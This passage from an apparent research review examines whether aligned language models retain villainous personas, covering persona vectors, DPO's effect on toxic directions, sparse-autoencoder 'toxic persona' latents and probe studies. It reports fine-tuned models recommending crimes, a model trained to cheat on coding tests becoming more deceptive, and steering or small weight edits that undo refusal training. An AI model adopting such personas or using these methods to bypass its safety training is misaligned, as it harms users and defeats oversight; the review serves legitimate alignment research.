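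In OLMo, the vector from Alex's own lines added 18.8 points on dialogue, less than the vectors from descriptions (21.5) and stories (25.5). It should have done much better than the others if speaking as a villain and describing one relied on different directions. Repeating the whole procedure with a second judge model put the dialogue vector ahead, with a score of 47.8 against 33.3 and 33.9, and it also led in Apertus. Speaking may have a component of its own, but even in those two cases the other vectors achieved at least 60% of the dialogue vector's effect.

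Shared directions do not show that the chat model still has the villain available as a speaker. The vector came from descriptions of someone else, so it originally measured something close to knowledge. A base model has no default speaker, so for it there may be hardly any difference between describing Alex and speaking as him. Adding the vector to the chat model shows that the Assistant's output responds to it, but the recognizer in the toy calculation would respond too.

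Moskvoretskii and colleagues go further and suggest that the Assistant is closer to a particular configuration of traits from pretraining than to a new representation. The transfer is compatible with this idea but tests only a small part of it, since it provides little evidence about where the Assistant's helpful traits come from.

The scores also do not always distinguish speaking as a villain from writing about one. In one steered continuation, the base model wrote that the narrator might be a sociopath but might also be a psychopath. The judge gave this an "evil" score of 81.6, although the passage is more a diagnosis of a villain than a villain's own speech. A chat model answering a direct question has less opportunity for this kind of commentary, so the problem is probably smaller in the transfer results.

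### What DPO changes

The table shows that the effect of the base model's "evil" vector falls by about half at the DPO stage. Moskvoretskii and colleagues link the fall in "evil" and sycophancy to preference data that counts against harmful content. That does not readily explain why the effect for humor, which is not harmful, also halved, from 6.4 to 3.2. The effects of vectors extracted from each post-trained model itself also fell by about half between SFT and DPO, from 32.3 to 17.2 for "evil" and from 23.3 to 11.0 for humor. DPO may have made the model harder to push away from its default manner in general. The preference data may also have favored serious answers.

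The conclusion also depends on which model the DPO model is compared with. The final model's own "evil" vector added 19.4 points, slightly more than the 16.5 points that the base model's vector added in the base model. This comparison is rough because the two models responded to different kinds of prompt, but it gives no sign that OLMo's post-training as a whole made "evil" harder to steer.

It is unclear how strongly SFT suppresses impoliteness. Steering the SFT model with its own impoliteness vector raised impoliteness by only 2.5 points, but steering it with the base model's vector, more strongly and at a later layer, raised it by 20.0 points. The smaller increase may reflect a poor vector or a poor choice of layer rather than strong suppression.

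There was already a proposal for how DPO could reduce a behavior and leave its direction usable. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a small base model. They trained a probe to separate toxic online comments from harmless ones, which it did with 94% accuracy, and then looked for parts of the model that write in the probe's direction. The output of an MLP layer is a sum over its neurons:

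MLP(x) = Σ σ(k_i·x) v_i

Here x is the activation entering the layer, k_i is the pattern that neuron i responds to, and σ is a function that passes strong responses and nearly blocks weak ones. When neuron i responds, it adds the vector v_i to the residual stream. Some of these vectors promoted insults and swear words.

Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic v_i hardly changed and, like every other set of parameters in the model, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their earlier values. Small changes across the earlier layers had shifted x, which lowered k_i·x and made the toxic neurons respond less. Lee and colleagues describe the toxic capability as bypassed, not removed. To check this, they multiplied the k_i of just seven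 toxic neurons by ten, and the toxicity score rose to 0.458.

A follow-up co-authored by Lee corrected part of this account, finding that a few silenced neurons explain only a minor part of DPO's effect. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took four pre-DPO models and set the activations of their toxic neurons to post-DPO levels. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect, with the highest figure in GPT-2 medium. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, about half of the neurons wrote less in the toxic direction and the other half wrote more, with a net reduction. The v_i again kept a cosine of 0.99 with their old values, which supports the earlier claim that DPO leaves the toxic directions in place.

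Toxic wording is much simpler than a character, and none of these experiments involved an Assistant. Multiplying k_i by ten changes the model's parameters, so the return of toxicity is not evidence of residual support in the DPO model itself. It does show that very small edits can undo this kind of training, which gives some reason to expect that a "suppressed" persona vector will still steer the model.

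### When the aligned model refuses to play the part

Zeng and colleagues ran the widest survey of persona vectors, with 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The list has 17 traits of a clinician, 19 general ones including "evil", eight of a primary-school teacher and nine of an AI agent. They steered each trait at several layers with strengths up to c = 2.5 and used gpt-oss-20b as the judge. With B as the trait's score before steering and Δ as its average gain at the highest strength, they sorted the traits as follows:

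- Natural: B ≥ 70 and Δ ≤ 10. The model already behaves this way.
- Steerable: B < 70 and Δ ≥ 10. The model rarely behaves this way, but steering brings the trait out.
- Intractable: B < 70 and Δ ≤ 10, or the method cannot produce a usable vector.

In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 were natural and one was intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 were natural and six, including "evil", were intractable. The traits that responded most to steering were often those developers try to train away. In Qwen3-8B, steering raised exaggeration by 42 points, impoliteness by 41 and hallucination by 39. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked ten of the clinician traits as undesirable, and none of those ten was natural in either model.

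Part of this pattern follows from the definitions, since a trait that already scores 90 can gain at most 10 points. "Intractable" also covers two very different situations, one where the model responds weakly to a vector and one where it refuses to provide the examples needed to build one.

"Evil" was steerable in Qwen3-8B, though not independently of other traits. When Zeng and colleagues added the "evil" and sycophancy vectors together, each at full strength, each trait's score was more than 20 points lower than when its vector was added alone. Of the 171 pairs of general traits they tried, 40 interfered in this way, and both traits were steerable in all 40. The cause may simply be that adding two large vectors at once makes the text incoherent.

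The "evil" vector could not be built from gpt-oss-20b's own answers because the model refused whenever the system prompt told it to be evil, leaving no answers in character to average. This is the selection problem from Anthropic's pipeline. Zeng and colleagues avoided this problem by using AMORAL-GPT-OSS, a public version of the same model fine-tuned to put completing a task ahead of honesty and consent. Its answers had a mean "evil" score of 55.6 under the "evil" instructions and 3.8 under the opposite ones. They built a vector from these answers and added it to the unmodified gpt-oss-20b, whose "evil" score rose to 61.6 at the best layer and highest strength.

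The standard deviation of that score was 44.4, close to the maximum of √(61.6 × 38.4) ≈ 48.6 for scores between 0 and 100 with a mean of 61.6. Scores reach that maximum only if every one is 0 or 100, so most answers must have been near one end of the scale or the other. The steered model probably gave a thoroughly evil answer about six times in ten, and an ordinary answer or a refusal the rest of the time.

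Some of the refusals appeared in the reasoning that gpt-oss-20b writes before its answer. The model would start reasoning toward something harmful, then recognize this and return to its safety policy. The system prompt in these tests did not mention evil, so it cannot have triggered the refusals, and the vector was present at every token. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to consult safety policies as it reasons, and steering evidently left that habit partly intact. In these cases the vector seems to have pulled the Assistant's reasoning toward evil content without replacing the Assistant with a villain, who would have little reason to keep checking the rules.

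The borrowed vector still provides evidence about the original model. Zeng and colleagues added it at one layer without changing the model's parameters, and the later layers turned it into evil text, so the amoral fine-tuning cannot have created that response. The vector is also more than the difference between a safe model and an unsafe one, because both of its averages come from AMORAL-GPT-OSS. Anything that this model does in all its answers, such as refusing less often, should largely cancel out in the subtraction.

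We do not yet know whether the original model ever produces this direction by itself. Fine-tuning may have strengthened a faint direction, or joined several that the original keeps apart, and the experiment then adds the resulting direction to the original model. Researchers could test this by measuring how far the original model's unedited activations lie along the borrowed vector in different situations. High readings when the model reads a threat or writes a murderer for a novel would suggest that it uses the direction to represent villains. The readings would count toward residual support only if they also rose when text alone led the model to answer as a villain in its own turn. Zeng and colleagues do not claim to have found a unique direction for harmfulness.

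They also acknowledge that they did not run controls with random directions or shuffled labels, or systematically test negative strengths. A large enough push in any direction might interfere with whatever produces refusals, and Tang and colleagues found that a persona vector can greatly affect refusals. Weaker refusals would not fully explain a score of 62, though, because a model that had only stopped refusing would still say to return the neighbor's lost wallet. Random directions also had little effect in OLMo, but those tests used base models, which had no refusal training to disrupt.

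The 61.6 figure may be too high for other reasons. It is the best result from 13 layers and several strengths, and picking the best of many noisy results tends to overstate the effect. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, was also scoring its own answers. Zeng and colleagues found similar trends when they compared it with GPT-4.1-mini on a third model's answers, but that comparison cannot show whether gpt-oss-20b favors its own writing. Adding random vectors of the same length at the best layer, and using an outside judge to score the answers, would address most of these doubts and take far less compute than the original sweep.

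## What have sparse autoencoders found about misaligned characters inside aligned models?

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without choosing a trait in advance or getting the model to play a part. OpenAI researchers used one to compare GPT-4o with copies that had become malicious after training on bad data, and found a latent in GPT-4o that is active on quotations from unpleasant people. When they amplified it, the aligned model answered like a cartoon villain. The comparison is good evidence that the latent existed before the bad training and helps drive the malicious behavior afterwards. It is weaker evidence about how readily the original GPT-4o would act as a villain.

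### From bad advice to ten latents

Researchers call the broad hostility that follows training on insecure code emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that training on bad advice has the same effect. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, each on 6,000 questions with wrong answers from one of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a copy trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Copies trained on correct answers stayed aligned.

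To see what had changed inside, they used an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents. They had trained it on activations from the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model as it processed 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. Instead of penalizing the sum of the strengths, this autoencoder keeps the 64 strongest latents at each token and sets the rest to zero. Wang and colleagues expected the representations that matter for generalization to form in pretraining, so they applied the same autoencoder, unchanged, to the post-trained GPT-4o and its fine-tuned copies. They then narrowed down the latents in four steps:

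1. They ran the models on 44 open-ended prompts and computed each latent's rise, Δ = mean strength after fine-tuning − mean strength before. They averaged the rise over nine misaligned copies and numbered the latents by rank, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest rise.
2. They took the top 1,000 and steered the original GPT-4o with each, using a push 0.4 times as long as a typical activation.
3. They kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment and tried each at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, choosing the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
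4. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment at those strengths.

Most of the 1,000 latents were not selected even though all were initially steered at the same strength, so a large disturbance alone does not explain the result. Picking the best ten of 1,000 tends to exaggerate their effects, but Wang and colleagues also tested the reverse and found that subtracting these latents from the misaligned copies made those copies less misaligned.

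### Latent #10, the "toxic persona"

Latent #10 had the strongest steering effect of the ten. In web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as two captured German servicemen laughing about their wartime attacks. In chat logs, it is most active on passages that users had flagged as offensive and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's rules. It responds especially to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. A random prompt of this kind had a higher peak activation than a random ordinary request 96% of the time, and than a random jailbreak of another type 93% of the time.

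When Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with latent #10 and offered it one wish, its answer was unlimited control over everyone's lives. Its design for a religion centered on power over others. Steering with this latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a different latent, associated with sarcasm, did increase factual errors. Several of the ten latents concern sarcasm or satire. The fine-tuned copies also differed in how they misbehaved, and no single latent reproduced any copy's mix of bad behaviors, so any character these copies take on is probably a blend.

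The rise in latent #10 perfectly separated the misaligned fine-tunes from the aligned ones. This is partly by construction, since Wang and colleagues selected the latent for its rise in nine of the misaligned models. But the rise also distinguished models trained on subtly wrong advice, which they had not used to rank the latents.

A more informative test mixed good and bad data. The latent rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The rise at 5% can't have come from the model processing its own villainous text, because the graders found none. That could explain a high latent in a badly misaligned model, since the averages can include the model's own answers. At 5%, the villain may have become more likely but remained too rare to show up.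 In the earlier toy calculation, raising the villain's log-odds from −13.8 to −8 would take it from one response in a million to about one in 3,000, which a small test would usually miss.

Latent #10 does not track bad behavior in general, though. Some models fine-tuned on ordinary human-written answers became slightly incoherent and gave misaligned answers with little activity in the latent. A copy of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests scored zero on the main misalignment test, even though the latent was more active and the model was more deceptive.

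### Knowledge of villains, or support for them?

Much of this evidence is consistent with a latent that only recognizes villains. A model needs something like it to follow a quotation from a cruel speaker. A model also has to identify what the user wants before it refuses a character-based jailbreak, so the response to these prompts is weaker evidence of support than it seems. The chat logs are inconclusive too, because they date from 2023, before GPT-4o existed. Other models wrote the answers in them, and GPT-4o was only processing that text. Steering would also work on the recognizer from the toy calculation.

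Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad advice amplifies misaligned personas from pretraining, because these make the bad advice more probable. To test this, they steered the original GPT-4o with latent #10 and measured its loss, which is lower when the model gives the training answers a higher probability. The loss fell on all the bad-advice datasets and rose on almost all the good-advice ones. Some of the bad advice is quite bland, such as a recommendation to take aspirin before a sauna to prevent nosebleeds. The latent therefore seems to make harmful advice more likely in the Assistant's own turn, not just a villain's vocabulary.

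Reinforcement learning provides different evidence, because the model has to write the bad answers itself before training can reward them. Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for bad advice or insecure code, and it too became broadly misaligned in most of the fields they tried. In its private reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or DAN, a character from a well-known jailbreak. A version of o3-mini without safety training became much more misaligned than the standard one. But safety training made no meaningful difference in GPT-4o, where supervised fine-tuning supplied the bad answers.

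Safety training may make bad characters less likely to appear unaided but hardly protect against examples that demonstrate them, which would reconcile these results. Wang and colleagues similarly propose that a model's initial behavior matters more in reinforcement learning. Both versions of o3-mini scored zero for misalignment before the bad training, so any difference in residual support was too small for the test to detect.

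Latent #10 is therefore probably more than a label for other people's speech.

One could test this directly by recording the latent's activation while GPT-4o responds to character-based jailbreaks, then comparing the cases where it complies with those where it refuses. Equally high activation in both would suggest that the latent reflects recognition of the character.

### Why a little good data restores the Assistant

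Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on secure code after training on insecure code had made it misaligned. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1% after 35 training steps, or about 120 examples. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

The loss measurements suggest why so little data is enough. Activity in latent #10 makes good advice less probable, so training on good advice reduces that activity. If the bad data left the mechanisms behind the Assistant's behavior intact, the training does not have to teach that behavior again.

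A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, supports that condition. It used the same autoencoder to look for latents that training on bad advice had weakened. The latent that weakened most is active on explanatory web text and, in chats, on the marker that opens each of the Assistant's replies. Turning it back up brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with no further training. Many of the weakened latents could restore good behavior in this way, but turning them down in the original model caused little misalignment, so weakening the Assistant is apparently not enough to produce a misaligned character.

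Good behavior can return while the latent is still raised. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report that latent #10 fell during retraining on health advice but did not get back to its baseline. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviors had not fully disappeared after 180 steps of retraining on secure code. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on health advice seems to have stopped the bad behavior from spreading to other topics without fully undoing what the model had learned. If the raised latent matters, the model retrained on health advice should relapse sooner when both models are trained on a few more bad examples, and testing this would take little compute.

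### Role-play features rise in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on good advice from the same field, to cancel out changes caused by the subject matter. The models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, while those trained on good advice almost never did.

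In all four models, the harmful advice strengthened features for role-play, jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features for refusal, empathetic language and the assistant's identity. This fits the idea that the model is moving away from the Assistant and toward other speakers. But most of the features that changed had no clear connection to alignment, and the researchers sorted the features by hand using automatically generated descriptions.

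They then steered the aligned models with 126 hand-picked features, 25 of which caused misalignment. The strongest was a feature in Gemma 3 27B that is active on requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant. Steering with it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. The steered model sometimes added that its cruel plans were hypothetical, which suggests that it kept some of the Assistant's habits.

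For the other three models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with features chosen at random from the same pool of strongly changed features. The random features produced average misalignment rates of 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the hand-picked features. They give no such figures for Gemma 3, so the 62% result lacks a matching control.

Their next experiment bears more directly on the difference between knowledge and support. They searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated the features behind misalignment, and found many descriptions of villains and stories of domination. Fine-tuning on the raw documents strengthened the intended feature in 21 of 23 cases but did not make the models coherently misaligned. Neither did fine-tuning on lightly cleaned documents presented as answers to suitable questions. Fine-tuning on new question-and-answer pairs that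 GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same material did produce coherent misalignment, up to 10.4% in Gemma 3, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random documents under the same conditions.

Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant role instead of creating a new one. If so, more text about villains would strengthen the model's knowledge of them, but its behavior would change only with examples of the Assistant acting like one. The failure of the cleaned documents complicates this explanation, because they also appeared in the Assistant's turn. Something about model-written text seems to matter as well.

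### Do some model families lose their toxicity features?

An appendix to *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating training data, compares toxicity-related features in three chat models. Mistral-7B-Instruct had the most, Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the fewest explicitly toxic ones, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was in between. Li, Wu and colleagues attribute the differences to safety alignment, which they consider weak in Mistral and strong in Qwen. The differences could look like evidence that post-training removes such features.

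Removal is a change, so measuring it requires a count from before post-training:

features removed = features in the base model − features in the chat model

The comparison includes no base models, so it gives only the last of these numbers. In an invented example, one family goes from 120 toxicity features in its base model to 90 in its chat model, and another goes from 60 to 55. The first loses six times as many features, but its chat model still has more. The families also differ in their pretraining data, and each model needs its own autoencoder, which may divide the same information into a different number of latents.

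It is unclear what the comparison counts. The text describes activated features, but the figure's caption calls them missing features, which is Li and colleagues' term for features present in a reference dataset and absent from a synthetic one. Another of their results makes it hard to believe that Qwen lost its information about toxicity. Before adding any synthetic data, they trained a simple classifier on each model's frozen activations to detect toxic requests. Qwen, which had the fewest explicitly toxic features, scored highest, with 51 out of 100, compared with 39 for Llama and 28 for Mistral.

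### What a fixed dictionary can miss

An autoencoder trained on a base model has a fixed dictionary of directions, but post-training may change the directions the model uses. Suppose the base model represents a villain along (1, 0), and post-training rotates this direction to (0.6, 0.8). A villain at strength 5 now gives the activation (3, 4). The old latent's direction captures only 3, and the remaining (0, 4) goes to other latents or into the reconstruction error. A researcher would see a 40% fall, even though the model represents the villain as strongly as before. If post-training rotated the direction to (0, 1), the old latent would capture nothing and the villain would seem to have disappeared.

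A sparse autoencoder could miss a character that first appears in post-training, since its dictionary may have no latent for it. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only existing features that grow stronger or weaker. Post-training can also give a latent a new use without changing its direction, for instance by connecting a villain detector to refusals. Labels based on pretraining text would not reveal this change, so it helps that Wang and colleagues also examined latent #10 on chats.

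Ranking latents by how much they rise creates a separate problem, because the largest changes need not be the ones that cause the behavior. In the open models, a feature's rank did not predict how well it steered. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead estimate how much each latent contributed to a particular answer:

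δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

Here d is the latent's direction, a is the current activation and ā is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient g measures how the loss on the answer changes as the activation changes. If g·d is −0.2 and the activation is 3 units above average along d, then δ is 0.6, so resetting the latent to its average would raise the loss by about 0.6. If the activation is at its average along d, δ is zero even if steering with the latent would have a strong effect, because δ measures only how much the latent contributed to that answer.

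Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied this method to a model trained on bad health advice. Its top 100 latents included more that could steer misalignment than the 100 latents whose activity rose most. The strongest was active on heated political argument and raised misalignment by 53 percentage points. It also made a model more likely to endorse users' beliefs when the model shouldn't. This latent looks more like a provocative style than a character, so a latent can produce villainous answers without representing a character.

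Wang and colleagues note that their case was fairly easy, since brief fine-tuning should leave most representations intact. For longer training, they suggest crosscoders, which are autoencoders that learn a shared set of latents from two models. The GPT-4o experiments all measure changes from a model that had already been post-trained, so they do not show how much post-training had lowered the activation of latent #10. Measuring that would require running the base and chat versions of GPT-4o on the same dialogues, with a dictionary that fits both.

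## Does a readable representation of a character influence what the model says?

Amplifying latent #10 in GPT-4o changed the model's output, but many representations that a probe can read have little effect on what a model writes. Others strongly influence its answers, and high probe accuracy is a poor guide to which ones do, so each has to be tested. Few such tests exist for discouraged characters, and the best evidence comes from studies of truth, preferences, emotions and harmless roles.

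### Three early arguments about probes

Language researchers debated what probes show well before anyone used them to look for villainous characters. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang pointed out that a probe is itself a trained model. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) summarizes their argument that a probe may learn the task on its own or rely on surface cues, even if the network does not represent the property.

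Hewitt and Liang's remedy was a control task. They gave each word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict the labels. A network has no reason to represent random labels, so a probe can succeed on them only by memorizing. They then compared the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a researcher has lines from 40 fictional speakers, half of them villains, and tests two probes on new lines from the same speakers. In the control task, a coin flip decides which speakers count as villains. A large probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the coin-flip labels, so its selectivity is 5 points. A small, tightly constrained probe scores 90% and 58%, for a selectivity of 32 points. The large probe is more accurate, but it may have done little more than learn to recognize the 40 speakers.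 Even a linear probe can do that when activations have thousands of dimensions, because a flat boundary can split 40 points there in almost any way. The small probe's result is better evidence that the model itself groups villains together, but it is not evidence that the grouping affects the output.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on sentence-comparison tasks built so that a property such as verb tense could not help with the answer. Probes could still read the property from the trained models, and much of the information came from the pretrained word representations. A discouraged character could persist from pretraining in the same way if post-training created no pressure to remove it.

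In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested use directly by removing the information. If u is a direction of length one that reveals the property, the basic step is

h ← h − (u·h)u

which leaves h with no projection onto u. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the villain's activation (3, 6) has a projection of 6.6 onto u = (0.6, 0.8), and removing it leaves (−0.96, 0.72). A real model has many more dimensions, and another direction may still reveal the property, so the procedure trains a new classifier and repeats the step until linear classifiers fail. The experimenters then measure how much the model's predictions change. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, summarize the main finding: how well a probe reads a property need not correlate with how much the model's task depends on it.

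Amnesic probing is hard to apply to a discouraged character, such as a villain. In an ordinary chat, the model does not speak as the villain and the direction representing the villain may be barely active, so there is little to remove and no villainous behavior to reduce. An informative test needs a context in which the model speaks as the villain.

### Readable information with little effect

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) tested whether directions that encode a thing's category can be used both to read the category and to change what the model says. For the second test, the researchers took a phrase such as "Paris is part of", subtracted the direction for France, added the one for Germany, and checked whether Germany became more probable than France. For living things in Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the right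 category 80% of the time, but the edit worked only 12% of the time. In Llama 3.2 3B the figures were 90% and 65%. Random directions of the same length almost never worked in Llama 3.1 8B, the only model for which the paper reports that comparison. Qwen may still use the category information along a direction that the method missed, so the 12% does not prove that the information has no influence.

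A representation can be easier to read in one model than in another and still have less influence on that model's choices. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models choose between pairs of tasks, estimated from the choices how strongly each model preferred each task, and trained a linear probe to predict those preferences. The probe's predictions correlated with the actual preferences at 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B and 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B. In Gemma, the researchers added the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. The model chose a given task about 1% of the time at the most negative steering strength and 99% at the most positive, while a random direction had no effect. The same methods had no comparable effect in Qwen.

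A probe can also miss information that matters. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model that counts shapes. They used activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count with more than 90% accuracy from the image patches that contained shapes, but copying the activations at those patches did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse on the same patches, but copying their activations flipped the answer. So a layer of a language model may help produce a villain even if a probe fails to find one there.

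### What a truth probe reads and what changes the answer

Tiwari and colleagues examined this mismatch inside a single probe. They asked Gemma-2-9B-Instruct whether factual statements were true or false and instructed it to answer wrongly. Their probe was a published "truth direction", which separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. They then used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents to split the probe's reading into parts:

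w·h ≈ Σ f_i (w·d_i)

Here w is the probe's direction, f_i is the strength of latent i, and d_i is that latent's direction. They ranked the latents by how closely d_i lined up with w, and again by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to small changes in f_i. The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 latents and 22 of their top 200.

Next they removed sets of 16 latents and counted how many answers flipped. They also measured how much the probe's reading changed relative to its original size.

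| Latents removed | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for contribution to the reading, counting strength | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The latents closest to the probe's direction moved the reading three times as far as those high on both rankings but flipped half as many answers, probably because closeness doesn't account for whether a latent is active. A latent with w·d = 0.9 and a strength of zero contributes nothing to the reading, while one with w·d = 0.2 and a strength of 10 contributes 2. Researchers who look for the latents behind a persona vector by direction alone could also select inactive ones.

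The paper's title overstates its results. Removing the whole truth direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the probe had found something the model uses. The most effective set of latents in the table also came from the probe's reading, once the selection took strength into account. In one test that removed latents high on both rankings, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False", only 4 changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Removing the latents made the model less likely to say "True" but did not make it honest. The main results come from one layer of one model, and truth is a much simpler property than a character.

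### Similar readings, different text

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied characters, though harmless ones, in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*. At every layer, a transformer stores two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, which attention uses when processing later tokens. Sun and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer a question about a dead sourdough starter as Nurse Reyes, a deadpan emergency-room veteran. While it generated the answer, they replaced its stored keys and values with those from a separate run in which it answered as Priya, an anxious beginner programmer.

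Each text was scored on how much closer its activations at layer 28 were to Priya's typical activations than to the nurse's. Replacing the store in the middle layers gave a score of 3.83, compared with 4.09 for the late layers and 3.96 for all layers. The texts differed much more than the scores. Priya's verbal habits, such as "um" and "oh no", appeared 15.5 times per 100 words with the middle layers replaced, 10.5 times with the late layers and 24.8 times with all layers. Only the middle-layer version kept a normal variety of words, while the other two fell into repetition, such as "three months, three months, three months". Replacing the early layers left the activations closer to the nurse's and produced almost none of Priya's habits.

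The stored keys and values also contained some information about the words Priya had already written, so Sun and colleagues used a control in which both runs had the same words and only the system prompt differed. In this control, the middle-layer score was 3.60, with 10.7 of Priya's habits per 100 words. With all layers replaced, the score was 2.83 and the habits fell to 3.3 per 100 words.

In all of these cases, a reading on Priya's side came with at least some of her way of speaking. The study therefore casts more doubt on whether a reading can predict how a character will come across than on whether it can predict that the character will appear at all. The study is also very small, with one pair of characters, one question and ten short answers per condition. Many of Priya's habits are hesitations, which damaged text might contain anyway, so Sun and colleagues do not claim to have controlled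 the model's persona.

The special role of the middle layers fits with *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain), which found that early layers build a representation of an assigned persona, and attention in the middle layers then uses it to shape the output. However, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong, 2026) reports that a model computes a refusal before the late layers determine whether it is expressed, and that the outcome depends on the persona. If discouraged characters work in a similar way, one could be active in the middle layers without appearing in the text.

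Conversely, a model can speak in character while an internal reading barely changes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested models playing historical people such as Darwin, using a truth probe on false claims those people would have believed. On the probe's scale, the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. After fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but the probe's score for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05. When challenged, the model stood by those beliefs 14% of the time.

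Sturgeon and colleagues compared this with a copy of the same model that had emergent misalignment. That copy gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time, but its probe scores for false claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities rose by 0.28. It defended 56% of the test claims under challenge. More intensive character training led the model to defend the historical characters' beliefs 62% of the time, while the probe scores for those beliefs rose by only 0.12. The claims differed between the experiments, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Still, neither how often a character appears nor how firmly it defends its views seems to indicate how far the probe's truth reading has moved.

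### Latents that recognize and latents that produce

Researchers usually name an autoencoder's latents after the text that activates them, as OpenAI did with the "toxic persona". *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that this text is a poor guide to which latents change the model's output. The paper distinguishes input features, which mainly respond to patterns in the text a model reads, from output features, which mainly affect what it writes.

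Both scores use a list of the 20 tokens that a latent's direction would promote most if it fed straight into the model's final step. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures how much the most favored token on the list gains in probability and rank when the latent is amplified after the neutral words "In my experience,". One latent in an early layer responded to the word "primary" and had a high input score. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though it had just read "primary". Steering with a latent that had a high output score for "hair" led the model to write a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair.

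Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Input features were common in the first half of the layers and output features in the last third, and few latents scored high on both. Keeping only latents with high output scores raised Gemma 2 9B's steering score from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. A written prompt scores about 1.07 on the same benchmark. They report a larger, nearly threefold gain because they compare their results with another group's lower scores for unfiltered latents.

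For characters, the corresponding distinction is between a latent that activates when someone else makes a threat and one that makes the model more likely to threaten. Latent #10 seems to do both, since villains' quotations activate it and amplifying it produces villainous answers. Arad and colleagues' scores would not settle such cases because they depend on a short list of tokens, and a villain can calmly recommend a dangerous dose without using any particular word. Many latents in the middle layers, where OpenAI found latent #10, also scored low on both measures. A score for characters would have to measure how amplifying a latent changes the probability of whole responses in character.

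A latent's effect can also vary with context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and compared how the scores of possible next tokens changed. Few latents had one consistent effect. Latents linked to stable facts, such as a city's country, had more orderly effects than latents linked to operations such as copying an earlier word, whose effects were mostly scattered. A villain latent could be more like the second kind, because what a villain says depends on the situation. It might contribute to a warning when the model reads a scam and to the scammer's next line when the model writes a thriller. Averaging its effects over both contexts could then make it look unimportant.

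### Reading about a villain, writing one and speaking as one

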